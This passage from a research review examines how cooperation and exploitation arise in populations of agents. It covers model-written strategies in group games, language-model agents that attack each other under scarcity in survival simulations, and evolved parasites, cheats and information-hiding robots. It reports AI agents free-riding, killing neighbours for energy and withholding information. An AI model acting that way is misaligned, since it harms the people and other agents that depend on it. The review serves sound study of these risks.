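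Otsubo and colleagues found that the most common strategy in groups of 12 matched others' contributions up to about half and then cut its own, which let it free-ride on generous groups. It coexisted with unconditional cooperators, and the population cooperated 56% of the time. When the researchers removed this strategy, defectors prevailed in groups of 9 or more. A group made up only of these partial exploiters contributes slightly too little for the project to pay off, so one unconditional cooperator can make up the difference and gain more than it contributes. Some exploitation can thus persist in a population and still help keep out worse exploiters.

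### What could reconcile the results

Zúñiga Bolívar noted the apparent conflict between the results for pairs and for large groups, and left open whether the selection rule or population size explained it. Neither can explain the gap between groups of 4 and groups of 64, because both conditions had 512 users and the same selection rule. That comparison is the strongest evidence that large groups undermine cooperation, because it isolates the effect of group size much better than the comparison with pairs does.

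Switching from the Moran process to imitation probably matters less than group size. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove that both rules belong to a class in which agents change strategy by looking at other agents' payoffs. In games where defectors earn more than cooperators, every rule in this class has the same kind of upper limit on cooperation. Rules under which an agent compares its payoff with its own target, or with what it would have earned by acting differently, can exceed that limit. The limit does not apply to pairs that play many rounds together, where reciprocators can earn more than defectors. But the proof suggests that replacing one rule in the class with another would not sustain cooperation in the groups of 64.

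The choice of models does not explain the difference between pairs and large groups either, since both kinds of experiment used GPT-5.4 Mini. In pairs, its aggressive agents were among the least successful and took over in only 2% to 12% of noiseless runs from an equal start. In the public goods and collective risk games with groups of 64, its Selfish agents became the largest part of the population. The model still makes some difference. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o.

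The results may depend on whether the models were told to be aggressive or selfish. A model told to be aggressive often wrote a program that defected even when this cost it money, while a model told to be selfish had a reason to cooperate wherever cooperation paid. The pair experiments therefore show that crude hostility does badly, but not how a carefully self-interested strategy would do. Such a strategy might settle into tit-for-tat, or it might find and exploit partners that forgive too easily.

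Anonymity is another possible cause. In a pair, an agent can tell from the number of cooperators what its partner did, but in a group of 4 it can't tell who defected. The groups of 4 and 64 were equally anonymous, so anonymity alone cannot explain the difference between them, though it may make cooperation harder to restore in large groups. More information about other agents doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), model-written programs could read each other's code, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

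The pair and group experiments also measure different outcomes. The pair experiments have no mutation, so an attitude that dies out never returns, and a run ends before cooperators can drift into leniency and allow defectors to return. The group experiments measure the average mix of attitudes over a long period, during which mutation keeps reintroducing both. An aggressive takeover rate of 13% therefore does not mean aggressive agents would make up 13% of a population in the long run.

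### Fixed strategies and a deciding experiment

The model-written programs in the pair and group experiments are fixed. They respond to moves in a match, but no agent rewrites its program after losing money, and users copy an attitude but not the code that earned the most. Real operators would probably copy successful code too, which could spread both better exploiters and better defences against them. The agents also cannot communicate, set up a reputation system or leave a bad group. Willis and colleagues used small models with little reasoning effort to save money, and they present their results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

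An experiment to separate the possible causes would use the same models, instructions and program for turning strategies into code in groups of 2, 4, 16 and 64. It would test each group size with and without visible identities, under both the Moran process and imitation, keeping the mutation rate and number of rounds constant, and would include a neutral control. The multiplier in the public goods game would have to be below 2, because at 2 a player in a pair gets their whole contribution back, which removes the dilemma.

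Further runs could raise the multiplier in proportion to group size, so that a contributor always gets back the same fraction of its contribution. If cooperation then survived in groups of 64, the low return on contributing would have caused most of the earlier collapse. If cooperation still failed, but recovered once agents could see who had defected and withhold help from only those agents, anonymity would be the main cause. Showing agents who had defected would probably help little if they could retaliate only by not contributing, since that punishes everyone.

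## Evidence on memory, stored resources and scarcity

The agents that played in groups of 64 knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Persistent agents may also have savings, records of their partners, and a shared resource that earlier play has changed. Any of these could help exploiters or their victims. For example, memory can help victims avoid agents that stole from them, but it can also help thieves target agents that failed to retaliate.

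### Memory length

Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied an endlessly repeated public goods game in which strategies respond to how often each side cooperated over the last *m* rounds. They calculated what share of cooperative strategies is robust, meaning that selection does not favour any uncooperative invader, and did the same for strategies that sustain defection. As *m* grows, robust cooperation becomes more common relative to robust defection. A longer memory lets cooperators punish an agent that defects only now and then. Defectors can also use memory to punish the occasional cooperator, but they would have defected anyway, so in this model memory helps victims more than exploiters.

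Stewart and Plotkin then let memory evolve in populations of ten agents that started with a one-round memory. An agent that contributed gave up 1 and produced 1.2, which the players shared equally. When agents played in pairs, defectors dominated at first, but memories lengthened, cooperators took over and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten agents played in a single game, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common than cooperation. As in the experiments with groups of 4 and 64, the gain from defecting grows with group size, here from 0.4 per round in a pair to 0.88 in a group of ten.

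A game that includes the whole population is the hardest case for cooperation. For any group size, the model has some robust cooperative strategies if the population is large enough, so longer memories might have helped the groups of 64, which were drawn from a population of 512. The model also leaves out the ability to recognise a partner from an earlier game, a kind of memory that many AI agents have.

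Longer memory also makes new kinds of strategy possible. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studies "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind but never let a partner earn more than they do, so an extortioner cannot get ahead of them. A strategy must remember more than one round to be a friendly rival.

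People seem to need only a little memory to cooperate. In the laboratory games reported in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, cooperation rose sharply when players could see any history, and it was highest when they could see two rounds. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found the opposite among language-model agents. They placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane, where each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby and could move toward or away from others. Every agent had randomly drawn personality scores and an instruction to maximise its payoff. They varied how many past encounters with each neighbour the prompt listed, and also ran a version without personalities.

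| Encounters remembered | Cooperation, with personalities | Average number of neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 | 51% |

Agents without memory gathered in large cooperative clusters, while agents that could remember three encounters scattered and defected. The agents with memory had fewer neighbours than the roughly three they would have had if placed at random. Memory helped agents avoid defectors but also broke up the clusters in which everyone was doing well. Hishiki and colleagues did not measure whether defectors used their memories to seek out trusting neighbours.

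The researchers attribute the collapse to how the model interprets its memory. They scored the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. A similar fall appeared in the first 30 of the 500 steps, which they take as evidence of a built-in tendency and not just a reaction to a society that had already collapsed. But half of the agents started as defectors, so even the earliest memories contained many defections. The experiment also reversed 3% of moves at random. An agent with 17 or 18 neighbours would see an accidental defection about every second step, and remembering these accidents can start the same cycles of retaliation that trap tit-for-tat players.

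The largest drop, from 90% to 26%, came when agents were given a one-encounter history. This added only an earlier move and its payoff, since agents without memory could already see each neighbour's current move. The wording or prominence of the history may therefore have mattered as much as its content. Personality also affected the results. Agreeable agents cooperated more, anxious ones cooperated less, and a few distrustful agents could damage relations for everyone. It is unclear whether other models react in the same way. Hishiki and colleagues also reported results for a small open model, Gemma 3, but have withdrawn them pending further validation. Nobody copied or removed agents in this experiment, so it shows how a model responds to memory but not which memory length selection would favour.

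### When the environment keeps the record

Past behaviour can also alter later payoffs through its effect on a shared resource. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled this feedback. Let *x* be the share of cooperators and *n* the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). When the resource is full, agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. When it is exhausted, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting swap places, so cooperation pays better. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two. The two quantities then change as follows:

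εd*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*n*)

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(1 − *n*)(θ*x* − (1 − *x*)).

Here θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource relative to the rate at which defectors deplete it, and ε sets how fast strategies change compared with the resource. Cooperators spread whenever the resource is less than half full. If θ = 2, the resource grows whenever cooperators make up more than a third of the population.

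Together these rules produce an endless cycle in which cooperators spread on a depleted commons and restore it, then defectors invade and deplete it again through overuse. A pool of checked answers that many AI agents draw on could behave similarly. An agent may need to check answers for its own use when the pool is nearly empty, but it does better using other agents' work when the pool is full.

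With other payoffs, the swings either grow, so that the commons spends ever longer near its extremes, or die out. The outcome depends mostly on how much higher the payoff is for cooperating than for defecting on a depleted commons when others defect. In one example by Weitz and colleagues, this advantage is 0.25 and the swings grow. By their formula, an advantage above 0.75 would make them die out. Even then exploitation would continue, because with θ = 2 the population settles at one-third cooperators and two-thirds defectors. How fast the resource changes relative to the strategies does not affect whether this model settles, but it can matter in the broader class of models analysed by Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*.

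All of this depends on cooperation becoming the better choice when the resource runs low. If defection has the higher payoff in every state, the model of Weitz and colleagues ends with only defectors and an exhausted resource.

### A two-state example

Cooperation can survive even that harder case if the same agents keep meeting. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) links two donation games. A cooperator gives up 1 in either game, and its partner gains 2 in the rich game but only 1.2 in the poor one. The agents play the rich game next if both cooperate, and the poor one otherwise.

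Suppose both agents play win-stay-lose-shift, which here means cooperating whenever both made the same move in the previous round. If one of them defects once, deliberately or by accident, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. The table gives the payoffs of the agent that defected, first if the two games are linked and then if the agents always play the same game.

| Round | Linked games | Always rich | Always poor |
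|---|---|---|---|
| 1: it defects, its partner cooperates | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2: both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: both cooperate | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Total if it had cooperated throughout | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

A defector gains 0.8 in the poor game and breaks even in the rich one. When the games are linked, a defector loses 0.8, because the agents must cooperate once in the poor game before they can return to the rich one. In general, with benefits *b*₁ and *b*₂ and cost *c*, win-stay-lose-shift is stable if 2*b*₁ − *b*₂ ≥ 2*c*. In simulations with 100 agents, populations playing the linked games soon cooperated almost fully, while those that always played the same game cooperated much less.

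Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight ways the number of cooperators can determine the next game. Cooperation evolved only in the two where mutual cooperation led to the rich game and mutual defection to the poor one, regardless of where one-sided defection led. In four-player public goods games, agents cooperated 90% of the time when any defection immediately sent the group to the worst game, 68% to 77% when the decline was gradual or delayed, and 15% when the game always stayed at its best. A resource that never deteriorates can thus be bad for cooperation, since it removes one of the penalties for defecting.

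These results may help explain why small groups of model-written programs did better when harvesting a stock that could vanish than in the public goods game, although the two games also differed in other ways. Groups of 64 did badly in both. Hilbe and colleagues relied on reciprocity between partners who meet repeatedly, and the threat of a poorer game is weaker when one agent among 64 can do little to prevent it.

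### Language-model agents on a commons

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource. Five agents running the same model discuss the problem and decide how much to harvest each month. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential to success.

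A small excess can quickly deplete a commons. Suppose a lake holds 100 fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100. Five agents can each take 10 fish a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake has 80 fish at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, fewer than the 60 the agents want. An agent that does not work this out may overharvest without meaning to exploit anyone.

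To test for this kind of miscalculation, researchers tell each agent the most it can take without shrinking the stock if every agent takes the same amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes this as a remedy for agents that cannot predict the long-term effects of their harvests. The instruction doesn't change the payoffs, so if it makes agents take less, ignorance must have caused part of the overharvesting. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) later used a GovSim commons to study self-governance. The original failures came from models that are now more than two years old. They also provide no evidence about selection, because the surviving agents leave no copies.

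### What private wealth can do

With private savings, the advantage from a single theft can grow over time. Suppose two agents hold 100 credits each, earn a 5% return per epoch and pay a fixed hosting fee of 5. Both stay at 100 indefinitely. If one steals 10 credits from the other, it has 110 and its victim has 90. The thief's return now exceeds the fee and the victim's falls short of it, so the gap widens by 5% per epoch. After 20 epochs they have about 127 and 73. Without any further theft, the victim goes bankrupt in epoch 48, when the thief has about 204. The fixed fee causes the bankruptcy, because without it both agents' savings would grow at the same rate and stay in the same ratio.

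Savings can also make theft less attractive. Consider an agent that can steal 20 credits but has a 10% chance of losing everything in the attempt. If it has 20 credits, stealing raises its expected total to 36, but if it has 400, stealing lowers its expected total to 378. If agents reason this way, generous starting reserves should reduce theft, at least until some agents run short.

Two experiments let language-model agents store food or energy and attack each other, though neither compared agents with different reserves under the same food supply.

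### Attacks when food runs out

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In the paper's version, agents use energy whether they move or stay still, and die when it runs out. They can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt describes these options without giving the agents a goal. Agents see where their neighbours are but not how much energy they hold, so they cannot target those with the most.

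In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Staying put used up 1 unit per step, so killing the other agent could roughly double an attacker's remaining time. The researchers repeated the test with a sentence added to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
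|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. A model with a true attack rate of 30% would have a 12% chance of never attacking in six trials. Even GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one would have about an 8% chance of happening if the added sentence made no difference. The gap between GPT-4o and the five models that never attacked is more convincing. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

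It is also unclear how much of the violence came from scarcity. When Masumori and Ikegami ran larger populations with food for 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often but still attacked occasionally, and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. They do not give attack rates for these runs that can be compared with the two-agent results. Agents in the larger populations could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them, so even with plenty of food, killing a neighbour could make room for offspring as well as supply energy.

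### Raising the cost of survival

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Ivan Pasichnyk varied scarcity more systematically. Sixteen agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived on a 9 × 9 grid with a fixed number of food sites, and each used up some food every turn as upkeep. An attacker lost a token and injured the victim but, as the rules describe it, gained no loot, so attacking helped mainly by removing a competitor.

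| Upkeep | Attacks | Attacks as share of actions | Trades | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 11.7% | 11 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 11.5% | 12 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 11.7% | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 14.6% | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 12.7% | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 9.5% | 8 | 1 | 20 |

The number of attacks fell as upkeep rose because agents died sooner and had less time to fight. As a share of actions, attacks stayed between 9.5% and 14.6% with no steady trend. This is some evidence against the idea that reserves keep agents peaceful. An agent's initial stock lasted more than 30 turns at an upkeep of 2 but only about 12 at an upkeep of 5, yet attacks made up only a slightly smaller share of actions at the lower upkeep.

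Pasichnyk emphasises the trades, which peaked at an upkeep of 5, and compares this pattern to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, by which people and animals perform best under moderate stress. The peak comes from a single run, and runs could differ greatly. Of two earlier runs, also with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food sites but on an older version of the program, one had 37 trades and 58 attacks and the other had 4 trades and 10 attacks. A third run of that version, with no upkeep, had 6 attacks, but the other two varied too much to attribute the low number to security.

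The most striking result was that agents competing for mates never attacked anyone in a 40-turn run. Eight "providers" could propose reproduction to eight "choosers", who accepted or refused, and upkeep was only 2. The agents made 17 attempts to reproduce and had three offspring. Pasichnyk suggests that they saw no sense in attacking potential mates, which would fit the theory of reciprocity. But the run also used a new version of the program, a smaller grid and extra actions such as sending messages, and there was no comparison run without mating. The explanation also doesn't cover why providers didn't attack each other, which could have improved their chances of mating. Something besides the value of mates may have prevented attacks.

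## Evidence from evolving programs, robots and artificial creatures

Language models learn about theft, war and bargaining from human writing before they enter a simulated world. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in programs and robots, usually start with agents that have no such background. Any parasites or predators that appear among these agents come from selection acting on random changes, within what the rules of the world allow. These exploiters may soon die out, persist alongside their victims, or displace them and have nobody left to exploit.

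### From one ancestor to parasites and cheats

Tierra, the sealed digital ecosystem that Boudry cites, is a classic example of parasites evolving without anyone designing them. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, in which programs copy themselves. Each program gets slices of processor time. When the memory is 80% full, a "reaper" starts removing programs, mostly old ones and those that make errors. Random changes occur during copying and, at a lower rate, throughout the memory. Nobody scores the programs, so a program's fitness is the number of copies it leaves. Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself.

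The ancestor program in Tierra finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, works out its length, reserves that much memory and calls its own copying procedure. One flipped bit can turn the marker at the start of that procedure into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, so its offspring lacks the copying procedure and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra stops programs only from overwriting each other, not from reading and running each other's code. The offspring searches nearby memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, for a neighbour's copying procedure and uses it to copy itself. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

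The parasite needed no new ability to arise. It lost the code for the longest part of its work and used a neighbour's code instead. It runs that code on its own processor time, so it harms hosts only by increasing competition for memory and processor time. It is still a free-rider by the test of whether its behaviour would benefit it if no others were present, because it makes no copies of itself without a host.

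A shortage of hosts limits this parasite's numbers. As hosts become rare, more parasites fail to find a copying procedure within reach. Each failure counts as an error and moves the parasite towards the front of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover. With mutation switched off, the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite repeated this cycle indefinitely.

When mutation was turned on, hosts also evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite and dominated for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to invade. Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions did invade. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one could live on it.

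The "hyperparasite" has a more drastic defence, which is to exploit the parasites. It is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying procedure, the hyperparasite's code keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyperparasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and took over the population.

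The survivors were close relatives, which made a new kind of cooperation possible. Programs of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Sharing the work this way helped them become 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheats of only 27 instructions then evolved that exploited this new cooperation by sitting between two cooperators and capturing control as it passed.

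Exploitation arose repeatedly in Tierra, and exploiters sometimes took over, but they did not wipe out the community. Some communities did die, but Ray attributes two of these deaths to a mutation rate that was too high for programs that had grown much longer. A third community died after he raised the rate sharply.

How common parasites became also depended on how Ray allotted processor time. He studied parasites in detail only in runs that gave every program the same amount, which favours short programs because they finish copying themselves sooner. When processor time was proportional to length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. Parasites were therefore "unbidden" only in the sense that nobody wrote or rewarded them. Ray still let programs use their neighbours' code and, in the runs with the most parasites, rewarded short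 programs.

Parasites may have kept the community diverse, though the evidence is a single comparison. Ray put 20 host programs of different lengths together without mutation, and only the eight shortest survived after 30 million instructions. When he repeated this with one parasite added, 16 types, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence keeps other species from crowding each other out.

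### When parasites destroy the system they live on

A host in Tierra can recover from parasites because it copies itself without help. Systems whose members depend on each other are more fragile. In a hypercycle, a model of early life by Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, each type of molecule helps the next one copy itself, and the last helps the first. A parasite is a molecule that is copied with help from one member but helps none of them in return.

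Let *h* be the amount of the helper, *r* the amount of the member it normally helps and *p* the amount of the parasite. In a well-mixed system, the recipient and the parasite meet the helper equally often. If they grow by *k*ᵣ*h* and *k*ₚ*h* per molecule and otherwise grow and decay alike, then

d ln(*p*/*r*)/d*t* = (*k*ₚ − *k*ᵣ)*h*.

A parasite that gets even slightly more out of the helper than the recipient does will keep growing relative to the recipient, however rare the parasite was at first. Scarcity protected hosts in Tierra, but it does not protect the recipient here, because a shortage of the helper slows the recipient and the parasite equally. Once the recipient has died out, the next member loses its help and dies out too, then the one after that, until the loss reaches the helper and finally the parasite. A chain of specialised AI agents could fail in the same way if one agent's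 useful output went increasingly to an agent that passed nothing on.

This argument fails if molecules meet only their neighbours. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Pauline Hogeweg simulated hypercycles in space. According to *Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information*, cycles with five or more members formed rotating spirals that resisted parasites. All the molecules in a spiral eventually descend from those at its core, so a parasite that arises in an arm eventually dies out, even if it does well locally. In a simulation by Complexity Explorables, parasites can kill an entire cycle, but they usually fail against cycles of six or nine members because they seldom find areas where the one member they need is abundant.

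In *Spatial gradients enhance persistence of hypercycles*, Hogeweg and Boerlijst (1995) later let molecules decay faster in some places than in others, and the cycles then persisted even against strong parasites. In these models, the same parasite can be fatal or harmless depending on which molecules meet. Operators of AI agents can partly decide which agents meet.

### What parasites did to their hosts in Avida

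Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, to study parasites that do severe harm in populations that mix freely. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, they ran 50 host populations with parasites and 50 without. A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to get the resources to copy itself. A parasite could infect any host that performed a function the parasite could also perform, and then took 80% of the host's processor time. All hosts began with one of the simplest functions, and harder functions gave them no extra resources.

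The hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. Hosts escaped infection by switching to functions that the parasites could not perform. The parasites in turn accumulated functions, often four or five each, so returning to an old function gave hosts little protection and they had to find new, usually harder ones. The increase in complexity depended on a varied parasite population. When the researchers kept only one host and one parasite at each step of coevolution, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites. Parasites that could not respond to the hosts' latest changes had a much weaker effect.

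Host populations survived in all 50 runs, while the parasites died out in 12. Even an exploiter that takes most of its victim's resources need not take over a well-mixed population if victims can change faster than the exploiter can adapt to them. The hosts' new complexity defended them against parasites but brought in no more resources than the simplest function. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts lost some of that complexity.

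Avida provides no evidence that parasites arise on their own, because the experimenters put them in. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida's free-living programs can't evolve into parasites.

### Robots that stopped giving food away

Concealment can also evolve without anyone rewarding it. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) used detailed simulations of real robots searching a 3 m by 3 m arena for food. The arena also held a poison source that looked the same from a distance. A robot gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost a point for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also shine a blue light visible to the others. Shining the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but only eight of the ten robots in a group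 could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Each population had 100 such groups. After each generation, the researchers selected the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores, recombined and mutated their genes, and assigned the offspring to groups at random. Robots therefore had no relatives to favour and no partners they would meet again. The experiment ran for 500 generations in 20 independent populations.

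In a comparison experiment, robots had to flash at random half the time. As they became better at finding food and staying near it, the area around the food grew brighter, and from about the tenth generation robots were attracted to blue light. Robots that found food therefore revealed its location. When flashing could also evolve, the information that light provided about the food's location increased until generation 16 and then fell sharply. After generation 52, robots were less likely to emit light near food than near poison.

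The robots never concealed the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never shone near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so shining near food became less of a disadvantage. Mutation could then keep some robots that did so in the population. When the mutation and recombination rate was 100 times lower in the second half of the run, robots shone near food less often, but the light revealed about as much as before because more robots had gathered there.

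It is debatable whether this is exploitation. Robots that followed a light were using another robot's discovery and crowding it out, so going dark was partly a defence against free-riders. A dark robot left the others no worse off than if it had been absent. The light also remained a weak indication of where the food was, so the robots were withholding information more than they were lying. But the group lost a useful source of information that had taken no effort to provide. AI agents that compete for the same customers could likewise stop sharing what they learn, even though they had been useful to each other before, and an audit for false statements alone would miss the change.

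### Predators in a large world

None of these experiments had more than about 15,000 agents at a time. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) simulated populations of over 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents had no reward or learning signal. They needed water, energy and a material called biomass to survive and reproduce, and each child inherited its parent's network with random changes. An attack killed every agent in a 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker, and the victims' resources fell to the ground, where others could eat them.

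The researchers built the attack into the world, so only its use could evolve. Some agents could see the cells around them and others were blind. The table gives averages over four runs for each world size. For comparison, it shows how many agents a 3 × 3 square would contain if the population were evenly spread, which is the number an attack in a random direction would kill.

| World | Sighted: attacks as share of actions | Sighted: kills per attack | Sighted: expected at random | Blind: attacks as share of actions | Blind: kills per attack | Blind: expected at random |
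|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.1%* | 0.86* | 0.48* |
| 256 × 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.58 | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.5% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 6.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

*Excludes one run in which the population died out.

Bejjani and colleagues emphasise that sighted agents attack seldom but accurately in large worlds, which they take as a sign of specialised predation. Crowding explains part of this accuracy. The 512 × 512 world had more than twice as many sighted agents as blind ones, so even careless attacks would have killed more often. At every world size, sighted agents killed about a third more than chance would predict. This still suggests some aim, and the true figure may be higher, because the researchers think sighted agents learned to avoid each other. Blind agents also killed more than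 chance would predict, probably because they gathered in clusters.

Selection seems to have made attacks rarer. An agent has nine possible actions, so one with a random network would attack about 11% of the time on average, compared with the 1.5% that evolved among sighted agents. Even at that lower rate, with 0.75 kills per attack, a typical agent would have about a 1.1% chance of being killed in each step, or about two chances in three over 100 steps. Predation persisted without destroying the population.

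World size had little effect on how often sighted agents attacked. It had more effect on blind agents and on how much runs differed from one another. Agents that could see only a 3 × 3 area behaved much like blind ones, and widening the view from 7 × 7 to 9 × 9 made little difference.

When the researchers halved the damage from each attack, so that a single attack no longer killed, agents attacked much less, ate more and reached larger populations. Attacking brought less benefit, so selection favored it less, and the researchers didn't have to forbid it or teach the agents restraint.

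Small worlds were dangerous even without predation. In separate experiments on a simulated beach, where agents could not attack, populations died out about 25 times as fast in a 128 × 128 world as in a 512 × 512 one. Agents without a compass wandered inland and died there, leaving their biomass where the others could not safely reach it, and the population in the water shrank for lack of it. Aaron Walsman, one of the researchers, explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that a larger population has more time to recover from an early setback. The collapse of a small population of agents is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless someone checks how the agents died.

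### Restraint without resets

An earlier and smaller simulation tested whether evolved agents would spare a resource they shared. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let thousands of agents live on a grid for a million steps. They never restored the food, which regrew faster where more remained nearby. Agents had a short-term memory and reproduced after keeping their energy high enough for long enough, so they did not need to outscore the others.

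Overpopulation nearly exhausted the food in the run that the researchers analysed in detail. Afterwards, agents that travelled far and ate whatever they found coexisted with others that stayed near a patch and let it spread. The researchers then tested 50 of the evolved agents in isolation. Nine ate less greedily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce, leaving a rich patch to grow. When the agents could reproduce during the test, consumption rose as new agents appeared, but the group later slowed its eating again.

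Restraint can therefore persist alongside greed, though the evidence is modest because three of the five runs collapsed and left no agents to test. Hamon and colleagues suggest that restraint may have spread because children are born beside their parents and inherit the same patch of resources, but did not test this. An AI agent copied to a different server would not inherit its parent's patch.

### Language models as the source of variation

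In the programming game Core War, "warriors" written in a simple machine language try to crash each other in a shared memory. Almost any random change to a warrior breaks it, and in 1991 Ray thought that such programs would probably never evolve. Researchers later evolved warriors with random changes, mostly in small memories. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify the warriors, and results in the game determined which changes survived.

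The researchers reward aggression directly, so the experiment is not evidence that aggression arises without a reward for it. At each moment of a battle, the warriors still running share the points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the other with 1.5. The experiment does show what selection adds to a language model's own attempts. A warrior that the model wrote without any selection beat 1.7% of 294 human-written programs on average. When the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of these programs, the warriors together could beat or tie with 96% of them, but a single warrior managed this against only 28%, as most had learned to beat one particular opponent.

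In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the warriors became better at beating opponents they had never met, and their results against these opponents became more alike, although their code did not. The convergence was slow and showed up only in averages over many runs, but it bears on Boudry's hope that many independent breeders will produce a variety of AIs. Here, breeders with the same aim moved towards the same behaviour, and comparing only the code would have missed this. However, all the runs used the same language model, and breeders with different aims might get more varied results.

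In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77% when warriors trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest. Operators could similarly test new agents against an archive of old exploiters, so that a forgotten trick does not work again. But the champions never changed after their own round, so the experiment can't show whether victims that keep adapting would limit exploiters, as they did in Avida.

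### From evolved programs to language-model agents

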